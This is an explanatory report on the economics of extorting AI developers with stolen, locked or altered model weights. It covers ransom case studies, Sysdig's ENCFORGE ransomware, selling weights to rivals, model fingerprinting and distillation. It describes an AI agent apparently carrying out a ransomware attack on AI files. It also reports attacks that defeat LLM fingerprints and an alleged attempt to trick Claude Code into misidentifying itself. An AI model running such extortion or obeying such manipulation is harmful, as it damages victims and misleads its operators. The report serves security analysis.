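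- CyrusOne runs data centres for customers that include Microsoft and Meta. ShinyHunters demanded $13 million from it in August and claimed to have floor plans, electrical diagrams and access records. CyrusOne had not paid when TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider* appeared. A company can't replace a floor plan as it would a password, and the same is true of weights.
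- GMO Internet Group, a Japanese provider of online services, received a demand for about $50 million on 21 October. Within six days the hackers were asking for $1 million, which GMO also refused, as IBTimes UK's *Japan's GMO Internet Group Faces Daily Leak Threats After Refusing Ransom* reports. The hackers then published what they said was customer data.

GMO's case also shows that an opening demand is a poor guide to the price. The formula gives the most a developer should pay. The least a gang should accept is whatever it could get elsewhere. If nobody else will buy the weights, that may be close to nothing, so a developer with a ceiling of $30 million might settle for far less.

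### Technology companies that paid

In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million of Uber's passengers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. The company disclosed the theft a year later, under a new chief executive.

Hackers copied call and text records for nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers from an account at the data company Snowflake. Wired reported that in 2024 AT&T paid a hacker about $370,000 in bitcoin and received a video that appeared to show him deleting the data. That November, another hacker posted what he claimed were AT&T call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. If the logs were genuine, at least some of the data had survived.

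PowerSchool, whose software stores records for thousands of North American schools, also received a video after paying the hacker who stole its data in December 2024. In May 2025, perhaps four months after the payment, extortionists contacted individual school districts with samples of the data PowerSchool believed it had paid to have deleted, and made new demands.

These payments are all far below the sums people imagine for a frontier model. Prosecutors said the hackers demanded about $2.85 million from PowerSchool, and AT&T reportedly negotiated its hacker down from $1 million. Both thefts affected tens of millions of people. The victims had plenty of money, so the payments were probably low because the victims expected to get little in return and the thieves wanted to be paid quickly.

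In May 2026 the education company Instructure said it had "reached an agreement" with ShinyHunters, which had stolen 3.65 terabytes of data from Instructure's course management platform, Canvas. The theft included about 275 million records belonging to nearly 9,000 organisations. *Instructure Reaches Ransom Agreement with ShinyHunters to Stop 3.65TB Canvas Leak* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Instructure received "digital confirmation" that the thieves had destroyed the data, and an assurance that they would not extort its customers separately.

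Instructure has not said whether it paid. IDM's *Instructure Strikes Deal with Canvas Hackers over Stolen Data* reports that a professional negotiator told Reuters it was fair to conclude some money had changed hands, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Canvas Parent Company Reaches Agreement With Hackers Behind Massive Breach* lists other outlets that reported a payment. The timing may have mattered as much as the data, because the attack came during final exams and ShinyHunters defaced the login pages of about 330 institutions a few days before its deadline.

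Popa (2026), in *US government body paid $1M in data-theft extortion*, reports that a US government body paid a group called Kairos $1 million to suppress stolen files, although the group had encrypted nothing. The evidence was a leaked chat and a trail of bitcoin payments, so here too the payment did not stay secret.

The FBI says ShinyHunters had extorted more than $70 million in 2026 by October, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (2026). A group can therefore profit even if only a small share of its victims pay, as long as it has enough victims.

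### What a promise to delete is worth

Police who took over the servers of the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024 found that it had kept data that victims had paid it to delete. According to Coveware, many advisers had until then recommended paying because they thought LockBit needed a reputation for honesty. They were wrong that it would delete the data, but they may have been right that it would not publish it, since a group can keep a copy secretly without releasing it. A developer cares mainly about whether the weights spread, so paying may reduce that risk a little even if the group lies about deleting its copy.

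But if the thieves keep a copy, they can lose control of it, whatever they promised. In June 2026 a new group named Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a company that helps businesses track their competitors. Someone reportedly paid Icarus to delete the records, but a second group then emerged with the victims' names and samples of the data. *Unnamed hackers steal stolen data from Icarus hackers* (Collins, 2026) reports that the second group had stolen these from Icarus. In September, ShinyHunters reportedly broke into Cl0p's leak site and demanded money from Cl0p. Any criminals known to hold a frontier model would be an obvious target for other criminals, and perhaps for intelligence services.

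Sometimes the original thief demands more money after being paid. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a group called The Gentlemen to delete data stolen in June 2026. In the autumn the group began naming MIP's clients on its leak site to get ransoms from them as well, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). Coveware's specialist told ASCII.jp that extortionists made one victim pay eight times.

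These stories overrepresent broken promises, because kept promises don't make news. Nobody knows how often a gang that has been paid keeps its promise permanently. But the stories show that q1 can be well above zero even when the gang intends to keep its promise.

### Why a developer might pay

The best argument for paying is the size of the possible loss, L. A developer whose best model leaks loses exclusive control of its main product, whereas a company usually keeps its customers after their records leak. Most businesses would avoid a stolen model and many hosting companies would refuse to run one, which limits the loss. But L could still be far larger than in an ordinary data theft, and then even a small reduction in risk is worth paying for.

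Publication is also permanent, because the developer can't withdraw the weights or fix a flaw in them once thousands of people have downloaded copies. A developer that refuses to pay therefore gives up any chance of containing the model. If it pays, it gains at least some time to help the police find the thief, release a better model, or warn people about dangers that the stolen one creates.

The danger to the public could matter more than the developer's lost revenue. If someone trained away a published model's refusals, it might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The developer might not bear the losses from such misuse, so its own L may be much smaller than the loss to everyone else. Executives who took the danger seriously might still pay more than the commercial loss could justify, and a gang could exploit this by choosing a developer that often talks about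 catastrophic risk.

Paying the thief may be more likely to keep the theft secret when weights are stolen than when personal data is. The law usually requires a company to tell customers when their records are stolen, so paying can't keep that kind of theft quiet. Most notification laws don't cover weights.

### Why it might refuse

The developer could never verify that the gang had deleted every copy. A video of somebody deleting a file proves only that he deleted one copy, and a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. This especially weakens the safety argument for paying. If the weights could help someone kill large numbers of people, the developer would have to act as though criminals still had them even after it paid, so it would still have to warn the government and prepare for misuse.

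Paying would also invite more demands. The same gang could return whenever it needed money, and other gangs would learn that the developer pays. Other developers would bear part of the cost of these further demands, so each developer might be tempted to pay while hoping the others refuse. Future demands raise C in the formula. If one payment leads on average to two further ransoms of $10 million each, C rises from $20 million to $40 million and the highest sensible payment falls from $30 million to $10 million.

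Governments would almost certainly get involved, which could change the calculation in several ways. Police might find the thief or seize his servers before he publishes, which lowers q0 and with it the value of paying. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the FBI acted unusually fast after ShinyHunters stole FBI staff's files in late September. Within about ten days, Jordanian authorities had reportedly detained a leading suspect. The theft of a frontier model might get a similar response. But a gang that expects arrest may publish the weights out of spite or give them to a friend.

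Even hiring a negotiator carries some risk. In October the FBI arrested a Canadian cybersecurity executive in connection with the ShinyHunters investigation, on charges that include extortion. A source told KrebsOnSecurity that the arrested man and another executive often knew about ShinyHunters' new victims before the victims did. No court has tested these allegations, but a developer would want to know who was negotiating for it.

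Weights also lose value within months. If an open model will match the stolen one in half a year, the developer is paying to protect a short lead. This is a good reason to refuse a large ransom when the concern is commercial, but it is less convincing when the concern is safety because, as Nevo pointed out, a terrorist can do the same harm with last year's model. A short useful life can even help the gang, as the earlier calculation shows, because it has to keep its promise for less time for the payment to be worthwhile to the developer.

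A developer would probably refuse to pay in most cases, especially if the model were already on sale and open models were nearly as capable. The developer's response is harder to predict if the model is unreleased and has dangerous abilities. It might then pay, perhaps with the government's knowledge, but the government might equally forbid the payment.

### What the law allows

American federal law does not generally forbid a private company to pay a ransom, unless the money goes to people or organisations under sanctions. Those under sanctions include the Russian group Evil Corp and the man whom prosecutors identify as LockBit's leader. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control can penalise a company for a prohibited payment even if it did not know who would receive the money. In its 2021 guidance on ransomware, the office said it would count a prompt and full report to law enforcement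 in the payer's favour.

A developer might struggle to rule out that its payment would reach someone under sanctions. Groups such as TeamPCP bring together people from several gangs, names like Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters pass between different people, and a thief may share the money with partners the victim never deals with. Sanctions therefore discourage payment even when the thief is not sanctioned.

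Some governments go further and ban public bodies from paying, as North Carolina and Florida do for their state agencies and local governments. In 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure, though DCOD writes as though the ban were already in force. None of these bans is aimed at a private American developer. Australia lets companies pay but requires many of them to report the payment within 72 hours, which makes it difficult to settle quietly.

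### Whether the ransom would justify the theft

In the earlier example, a gang had a 2 percent chance of getting the files and a 20 percent chance of being paid. At those odds, a planned attack would lose $130,000 on average even with a ransom of $30 million, the top of the developer's range. To be as profitable as ordinary extortion, the attack would need a ransom of $80 million, more than ShinyHunters is said to have collected from all its victims in most of a year.

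Payments of that size are rare, but Bloomberg reported that the American drug distributor Cencora paid $75 million after a data theft in 2024. The case suggests that a large company can raise such a sum and may be willing to pay it, although stolen health records create different pressures from stolen model weights.

A gang that found the weights by accident would be in a much better position. With the example's 50 percent chance of copying them out, a $30 million ransom would make the attempt worth about $2.9 million. Even a $1 million ransom, the amount GMO refused to pay, would make it worth $40,000, well above the $7,000 from a week of ordinary extortion. The attempt can therefore be worthwhile for such a gang even if the developer is unlikely to pay or would pay relatively little.

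### Threatening to reveal the theft itself

A thief could threaten to reveal the theft rather than publish the model. Disclosure would hurt the developer most at a bad moment, such as just before a share sale or while a regulator was examining its security.

Criminals already put pressure on victims by alerting regulators and journalists. In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for failing to disclose the attack. Scattered Lapsus$ ShinyHunters, a hacker alliance with almost the same name as the group that threatened Salesforce, alerts journalists and regulators while it threatens executives and their families. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), some victims reportedly pay, perhaps as much to stop the harassment as to contain the data.

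Suppose a developer plans to sell $20 billion of shares, and news of the theft would lower the price by 2 percent. Hiding the theft would let the developer raise $400 million more, but it would keep that gain only if the secret lasted. If the theft mattered that much to investors, selling the shares without disclosing it could be securities fraud. Once the truth came out, buyers could sue for what they had overpaid, roughly the same $400 million, and regulators could add penalties. The leaked chats of Kairos and the Silent Ransom Group are reasons to doubt that the secret would last.

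A company whose shares already trade in the United States generally has to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety, and the Justice Department did so for AT&T in 2024.

Uber is the clearest warning against paying hackers during a regulatory inquiry. When the hackers contacted the company in 2016, the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating its security because of an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, helped to arrange the payment and kept the new breach from the commission. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the inquiry and concealing a crime, and he was later sentenced to three years' probation. His offence was concealing the breach, not paying the hackers, but anyone who pays a thief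 to hide a theft from investigators is likely to do both.

Outside such an inquiry, rules on reporting stolen weights vary. Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to reporting serious security breaches, including theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. California's law on frontier AI requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer could therefore obey the law and keep the theft out of the news, which would leave the thief able to threaten to reveal it.

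The developer can end a threat to reveal the theft by disclosing it first, but disclosure wouldn't end a threat to publish the weights. Coveware similarly advises law firms that openness with clients is the antidote to extortion. A developer might still pay to keep the theft quiet for a few weeks, but the price would probably be modest.

The thief, however, can make this threat with only part of the file. If a limit on outbound data stops him at 40 percent, he has no working model to publish, but he can still prove that he broke in. The size of the weights therefore gives the developer little protection against this kind of blackmail.

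## Locking or destroying weights for ransom

A gang needs a complete copy of a model to threaten to publish it, but it can use ransomware to lock the files where they are without copying them. Security professionals call this denial, because the owner loses the use of its files, and distinguish it from disclosure, in which outsiders obtain them.

A gang that locks or destroys weights needs no buyer, and an egress limit doesn't stop it, because it only has to send in a small program. Copying out a terabyte at 10 Mbit/s takes about nine days, but encrypting it in place takes a little over eight minutes if the storage system can rewrite two gigabytes a second. Many gangs encrypt only parts of each file, which is even faster and makes the file just as unusable.

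The victim can also ask the gang to decrypt one file as a test before paying, but it can't verify a promise to delete stolen data. This difference may partly explain why encryption victims in Sophos' survey paid so much more often than Coveware's clients did after thefts without encryption, though the two samples differ in other ways.

Locking a developer's weights gives extortionists little leverage if the developer has a good backup, because it can restore the weights without the decryption key. But a developer well protected in this way could still be exposed to extortionists who threaten to publish stolen weights.

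### ENCFORGE

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported ransomware, called ENCFORGE, built to encrypt AI models. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes how an operator that Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER entered through an unpatched server running Langflow, a free tool for building AI applications, and ran ENCFORGE on the host machine. Sysdig judges that an AI agent carried out the attack, partly because the attacker diagnosed and fixed its own failures so quickly.

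ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including the common formats for model weights, checkpoints (copies of a model that developers save during training), and training datasets. It also looks for Apple office documents and stored passwords, so models were not the only target. But the operator can add more file types, and the examples in the program's help text are LoRA adapters (small files that hold the changes made by fine-tuning) and an older format for weights. The Hacker News points out that the author of a general-purpose file locker would have little reason to mention either.

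The program has no function for stealing data. Clark found no networking code in it, no leak site, and no evidence that the operator copied anything out during the attack. Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, describes the threat as destruction rather than disclosure. Ransomware attacks without data theft are now in the minority, since most of the incidents Google Cloud studied also involved theft.

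It is unclear whether the attack hurt anyone, and nobody is known to have paid a ransom. According to The Hacker News, Sysdig disclosed a single session and did not name the organisation or publish the number of files the operator encrypted. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the operator succeeded in deploying ENCFORGE on the second attempt, but it doesn't give the number of encrypted files either.

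The Langflow server may have been a decoy, though Sysdig doesn't say so. The operator got into the same unpatched server twice, the second time after Sysdig had published its report on the first attack, and Sysdig recorded both attacks in great detail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* reports that Sysdig had planted a trap for AI agents in another vulnerable system it was watching. If the Langflow server was also a decoy, it probably held no model that anyone would have missed.

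Paying the ransom in JADEPUFFER's first attack would not have recovered the data. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that the agent moved from the Langflow server to a company's database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals, but never saved the key or sent it to anyone. The bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, but it also belongs to an active wallet, so Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled it or the AI had repeated it from its training data.

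Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel was less impressed than Sysdig. His colleague Scholes (2026) reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* that Walton thought a human, who seemed distinctly unskilled, was still directing the AI. Clark accepts part of this. According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, he clarified that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim.

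ENCFORGE fixes the worst of the earlier mistakes. It encrypts the encryption key so that whoever holds a second, private key can recover it, so the operator could in principle restore a victim's files. But the ransom note gives the same email address as before. A victim who looked up the address would find that the last person to use it had thrown away the encryption key, which would discourage the victim from paying.

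The case shows that at least one criminal operator thought model files were worth holding to ransom. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, told SC Media (*JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware returns, targets AI assets with ENCFORGE payload*) that attackers go after whatever a business values most, because that is what it will pay to recover. Her prediction is reasonable, but one attack on one exposed server can't confirm it and provides almost no evidence about frontier developers.

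By November nobody seems to have reported another ENCFORGE victim or an imitator. In late October, Infosecurity Magazine's *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* quoted Behnaz Karimi, who had just released a free tool for assessing such risks, as saying she was "slowly seeing" ransomware attacks on AI systems. One of her two examples, an alleged attack on the drug company Novo Nordisk in June, would be theft rather than locking a company out of its own models, since the hackers claimed to have stolen AI models.

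A survey by the security firm Semperis produced a much larger number. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reports that 44 percent of ransomware victims said attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems. But an attacker can exploit a company's chatbot or AI agent without touching any weights, so the survey doesn't show that locking models is common.

### What a company without a backup might pay

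Clark estimates that rebuilding a typical encrypted model that a company has fine-tuned for its own use costs between $75,000 and $500,000. The estimate covers engineers' time and rented computing power for several training runs, but not sales lost during the weeks or months of retraining. The estimate is per model, and companies often keep several on the same storage, so rebuilding five at $200,000 each would cost $1 million. If the training data was on the same machine, the company would have to reconstruct that first.

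Sysdig sells products that protect against such attacks and doesn't show how it calculated the range, so the figures are best treated as rough. The post's claim that encrypted model files "cannot be restored" is also too strong, because a company could restore them from the offline snapshots that Sysdig recommends keeping.

A finished model is easier to back up than most business data. Its weights don't change, so one copy remains good for as long as the company uses the model, whereas a customer database changes every minute and even yesterday's backup is out of date. Clark's concern about the gap between the last backup and the attack applies mainly to models that are still in training or that the company often fine-tunes. A company that started from an open-weight model can also download the original again, so it loses only its own fine-tuning.

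For a company with no backup, the most it should pay is calculated as for a publication threat, with the cost of rebuilding as the loss. Suppose rebuilding would cost $300,000 and the company sees a 70 percent chance that the gang's key will work. It should then pay at most $210,000, less any other costs of paying. That is about three times the $60,000 to $80,000 that the Israeli company's representative called usual, so a gang could make quite a lot of money from badly prepared companies. A company with a good backup should pay no more than it would save by recovering faster.

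Gangs know this and attack the backups too. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that ransomware from the Qilin and INC groups can delete the snapshots a victim could use to restore its machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* describes an attack that September in which the intruder's first recorded step was to take passwords from the backup system. A second copy therefore offers little protection if the same administrator's account can erase it. Sysdig recommends copies that are either offline or immutable, meaning nobody can alter them.

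### A frontier developer's finished models

A developer that sells access to a model has to run it on many servers, often in several data centres, and each site needs a copy of the weights. To deny the developer its model, a gang would have to lock or destroy nearly every copy. Its chance of doing so depends less on the number of copies than on whether one intruder can reach them all. If the gang had an even chance of locking each of five separately controlled copies, it would lock all five about 3 percent of the time. Its chance would be 50 percent if one administrator's account, equally hard to break into, controlled all five.

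Keeping many copies of a model's weights makes them harder to lock for ransom but easier to steal, since a thief needs only one copy. A developer can avoid most of this tradeoff by keeping one encrypted copy offline and storing the key elsewhere. That copy would cost very little compared with the model, and the leading developers very likely have something similar already.

A gang could still interrupt the service. If it locked the servers at one large site, customers might lose access until the developer reloaded the weights from somewhere else. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales takes in about $5.7 million an hour, but an outage would cost it less than that because many customers would come back later. The gang's decryption key would help only if it arrived before the developer restored the service on its own, so the gang would have hours rather than weeks to negotiate.

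### A training run in progress

An unfinished model is more exposed. Its weights change constantly, so an old copy is worth less than a recent one, and fewer machines hold the recent ones. Developers save checkpoints so that they can resume after a hardware failure, but a checkpoint on the same storage as the training run may not survive an attack. What matters is the age of the last safe copy, meaning the last one the intruder could not reach. If c is the daily cost of computing and d is the number of days since that copy, the loss is

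c × d.

A training run that costs $100 million over 100 days, for example, costs $1 million a day. Developers don't usually publish how often they move checkpoints to safe storage, so the figures below are only illustrative.

| Age of the last safe copy | Run costing $100,000 a day | Run costing $1 million a day | Run costing $5 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $4,200 | $42,000 | $210,000 |
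| One day | $100,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| One week | $700,000 | $7 million | $35 million |
| 30 days | $3 million | $30 million | $150 million |

A developer that copies its checkpoints to safe storage every day would lose little even on a very expensive run, but one that goes a month without making a copy could lose as much as it might sensibly pay to prevent publication in the previous section's example. The table also leaves out the cost of a late release, which could exceed the cost of the computing if a competitor released its model first.

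The developer should not pay the full amount in the table, though, because it can start retraining while it waits for the key. In ENCFORGE's ransom note, the attackers promise payment instructions and a key within 48 hours of contact. Suppose the last safe copy is a week old and the run costs $1 million a day. If the key arrives after two days, it saves the remaining five days of retraining, or $5 million. If the last safe copy is less than two days old, the developer will have caught up before the key arrives. This assumes that the developer has clean machines to train on, which could take time to arrange after an attack.

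In the earlier example, the gang had a 2 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of being paid. At those odds, a gang that planned an attack for a $5 million ransom would lose $230,000 on average. To earn as much as it would from ten weeks of ordinary extortion, it would need to succeed about 32 percent of the time, and the company would also need to have neglected its backups for a week.

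Locking makes more sense for a gang that has broken in but can't copy the weights out, for example because of an egress limit. Encrypting them gives it another way to make money from the break-in, and even a 5 percent chance of collecting $5 million is worth $250,000 before costs. Locking the weights and also threatening to publish them is harder, because the gang has to finish copying them before encryption reveals the break-in.

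### Tampering with a model

A criminal could also alter a model without locking it, then demand money to reveal the changes. There is little evidence that criminals do this to weights. Karimi's other example in Infosecurity Magazine was an April 2025 report on ransomware groups using data poisoning, which means slipping misleading examples into a model's training data. This changes the model only if the developer trains it on the altered data.

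A developer could check a finished model for tampering by comparing the file with a safe copy, and replace it if the two differed. A model in training is harder to check because its weights are supposed to change. The developer might have to go back to a checkpoint from before the break-in. If the intruder had been inside for a month, that could set training back as far as losing a month of checkpoints to ransomware.

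## Selling stolen weights to a rival company

A gang that gets nothing from the developer could try to sell the weights to the developer's competitors, which have an obvious use for a frontier model and often have plenty of money. Nobody has documented a company buying model weights from criminals, and the reported sales of stolen source code remain unconfirmed. A sale makes sense only if the buyer can run the model, believes the files are genuine, can hide where they came from, and stands to gain more than it risks.

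A rival company that bought stolen weights would have bigger problems than running the model. A company that trains large models already has the chips, and its engineers could probably write software for an unfamiliar architecture within weeks.

The buyer and seller would struggle to trust each other. The seller could show that it has the model by running it offline on questions the buyer chooses, but one side would still have to hand over the files or the money first, and neither could sue if the other cheated. The purchase would also give an extortion group proof that the buyer had committed a crime. The group could demand more money a year later, and a company that had built its products on the stolen model would find it very hard to refuse.

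Let G be what a genuine copy is worth to the buyer, compared with the best model it could get legally and after the costs of running and disguising the stolen one. Let a be the chance that the copy is genuine, e the chance that somebody exposes the purchase, and D what exposure would cost. The most the buyer should pay is

aG − eD.

Suppose a genuine copy of the weights would be worth $300 million to a leading developer, the files on offer have an 80 percent chance of being genuine, and exposure would cost the company $5 billion in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. The company should then refuse the files, even for free, if the chance of exposure is 4.8 percent or higher.

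### Coca-Cola's secrets, offered to Pepsi

In 2006 three people tried to sell Coca-Cola's secrets to Pepsi. *United States of America versus Joya Williams* (2008), a ruling by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts the scheme. Joya Williams, an executive assistant at Coca-Cola, had copies of confidential marketing documents and a sample of a new product. She asked an acquaintance, Edmund Duhaney, to find out whether another company would pay for them, and he brought in a friend, Ibrahim Dimson. Williams told the two men that this happened all the time in corporate America and that Pepsi would be interested.

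On 8 May Dimson sent a senior vice-president at Pepsi a letter in an official Coca-Cola envelope. He called himself "Dirk", claimed to be a high-level employee, and offered Coca-Cola's marketing plans for the next four years to the highest bidder. He gave Pepsi an exclusive option for two weeks. On 19 May Pepsi faxed the letter to Coca-Cola, which took it to the FBI.

An FBI agent posing as a Pepsi representative then telephoned Dimson. Dimson faxed him 14 pages as proof and asked for $10,000 in "good faith money". In June they met at Atlanta's airport, where Dimson handed over more documents and the product sample. The agent paid him $30,000 in a Girl Scout cookie box and promised another $45,000 once tests showed the sample was genuine, according to *Feds Make Three Arrests* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia, 2006). They later agreed on $1.5 million for everything else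 Dimson had. The FBI arrested all three on 5 July, the day of the sale.

Williams received eight years in prison, Dimson five and Duhaney two. The Los Angeles Times' *Stiff sentence given in Coca-Cola case* reports that the sentencing guidelines recommended 63 to 78 months for Williams, but the judge thought this "the kind of offense that cannot be tolerated in our society". He also ordered Williams and Dimson to repay $40,000 each, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *Ex-Employee of the Coca-Cola Company and Co-Defendant Sentenced for Stealing Trade Secrets*. The FBI had paid $40,000 in total, according to the appeals court.

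The terms of the sale were sensible for strangers who didn't trust each other. Dimson sent samples first, took part of the price on delivery, and agreed to wait for the rest until the buyer had tested the goods. Someone selling model weights might propose similar terms. These terms protect the buyer against fakes, but the seller still risks dealing with an undercover police officer.

Pepsi's decision was fairly easy, because a competitor's marketing plans would have been worth little to it compared with the damage from a scandal. A frontier model would be worth much more to a company that had fallen behind. A company that accepted such an offer would also have kept quiet. The case is good evidence that an unsolicited offer to a large American company is dangerous for the seller, but weaker evidence that every company would respond as Pepsi did.

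### What American law does to a buyer

Prosecutors charged the three under the Economic Espionage Act, which applies to buyers as well as sellers. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly buy, receive or possess a stolen trade secret if the buyer means to benefit someone other than the owner and knows that this will harm the owner. Executives who approved such a purchase could go to prison for up to ten years.

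A company that buys stolen weights can be fined up to $5 million or three times what the weights are worth to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the company avoided. RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, so the maximum fine for buying a stolen model that cost that much to train would be at least $234 million.

The developer could also sue the buyer under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A court can order the buyer to stop using the secret and award the developer its losses and the buyer's gains. If the buyer acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. In urgent cases, it can have the files seized before the buyer knows about the lawsuit. The order to stop might hurt the buyer most, since a company that had replaced its own model with the stolen one would have nothing to sell.

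A broker who sold the model under another name would give the buyer little protection. A criminal conviction requires that the buyer knew of the theft, but a civil claim can succeed if the buyer had reason to know. A frontier model from an unknown seller, with no training records and a price far below its training cost, would give any buyer reason to suspect theft.

Large companies also struggle to keep such purchases secret. Someone has to approve the payment, someone has to disguise it in the accounts, and engineers have to load the model. If 20 people know and each has a 98 percent chance of staying silent, the chance that at least one talks is about a third. That risk alone would be far too high for the leading developer in the example above.

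### Secrets that rivals did obtain

Plenty of companies have been less scrupulous than Pepsi, but they usually got the secrets from somebody who worked for the owner.

American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, supplied the software that controlled wind turbines made by Sinovel, its largest customer. In 2011 Sinovel recruited an engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary, who copied the source code and adapted it so that Sinovel could run its turbines without paying for the software. His new contract was reportedly worth about $1.7 million. American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value and cut almost 700 jobs.

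In 2018, a federal jury convicted Sinovel of stealing from American Superconductor. The court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, and Sinovel agreed to pay American Superconductor $57.5 million, seven years after the theft. That payment was roughly a tenth of the loss, which the judge had put at more than $550 million. Sinovel was a customer rather than a rival, but the case shows that a company can fare fairly well after stealing, even if it is convicted.

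Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, accused Uber of benefiting from about 14,000 files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before he left Google in 2016. He founded a company that Uber bought within months. Uber denied using the secrets but settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the chips and software Google uses to train AI models. He had copied more than a thousand files while working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. Grimes (2019), in *Former Coca-Cola Scientist Charged Alongside Chinese Co-Conspirator*, describes the earlier indictment of a Coca-Cola scientist over secrets worth more than $100 million, which she planned to use in a business. A jury convicted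 her in 2021.

A rival company has several reasons to prefer an insider to a gang. The company can check who an engineer is and whether he worked on what he claims. The engineer can explain how the stolen material works and fix it when it breaks. A salary or the purchase of a start-up is also an ordinary business expense, whereas a large cryptocurrency payment to strangers is hard to explain innocently.

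The last advantage is smaller for weights. An engineer can remember a training method and recreate it for a new employer, which may be hard to prove and isn't always illegal, but weights have to be transferred as a file. A company with a willing insider might therefore prefer to learn the methods and train its own model, especially because the methods would also help with later models. Ding took technical documents and is not known to have taken any weights.

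A gang has something to offer a company that has no insider or wants a finished model immediately. The gang could also recruit an insider and act as a go-between. But the buyer would still be dealing with criminals who extort companies, and they could extort it too.

### How a developer might recognise its model

A buyer who sells access to the stolen model lets anyone test it, including the developer. The developer can look for a fingerprint, a feature that identifies the model as its own, such as the hidden passphrase Banerjee suggested. He described the passphrase as one of many possible methods and did not consider how a thief might defeat it.

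In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Anshul Nasery and colleagues played the part of a dishonest company running somebody else's model. They attacked ten published fingerprinting methods and bypassed all of them while keeping the model useful to ordinary customers. Many fingerprints rely on strange questions to which the model has memorised an exact answer. The company can block questions that don't look like normal language, or suppress answers to which the model assigns unusually high probability. A developer can plant many such questions and keep them secret, but it should not count on them against a rival with good engineers.

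Comparing the weights directly is more reliable. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Sally Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently or one derives from the other. Training starts from random weights, and traces of them survive later fine-tuning. One of the tests works even if someone has rearranged the weights to disguise them. However, the developer needs the rival's weights to run these tests. If the rival keeps its model closed, the developer has to persuade a court to order disclosure, which requires some evidence of theft beforehand.

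The model's ordinary answers can raise suspicion but seldom show whether its weights were stolen. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, people shared a screenshot in which the model called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. A stolen copy of Claude might do this, but so might a model trained on Claude's answers or on web pages full of them. Nobody seems to have accused Moonshot of stealing weights.

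A careful buyer could keep the model private, use it to write code or produce training data, and sell only the results. Outsiders could not test the stolen model, so the theft could be exposed only by an employee, the thieves or a mistake. American Superconductor's technicians reportedly discovered the copied software while examining a turbine in China. Waymo said it grew more suspicious when a supplier accidentally sent a Waymo employee a drawing of Uber's circuit board.

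### Cheaper ways to catch up

Using the stolen weights privately would hide the theft better, but the weights would be worth less to the buyer, because a company can legally hire people, download models and generate training data in other ways.

In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, about what Banerjee imagined a state paying for stolen weights. Those researchers could help build several generations of models, and Meta could announce that it had hired them. A company that only needs a good model can download an open one. According to The Insider, the open model Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on some tests and trailed only the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI. A buyer of stolen weights would be paying for the difference in performance between open models and those flagships.

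Distillation is probably the closest substitute for a stolen model. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

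The companies allegedly sent their questions through resellers called transfer stations, which hide customers' locations, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Their software switched routes when the model's developer blocked one, and checked whether answers had been deliberately spoiled. According to the advisory, MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

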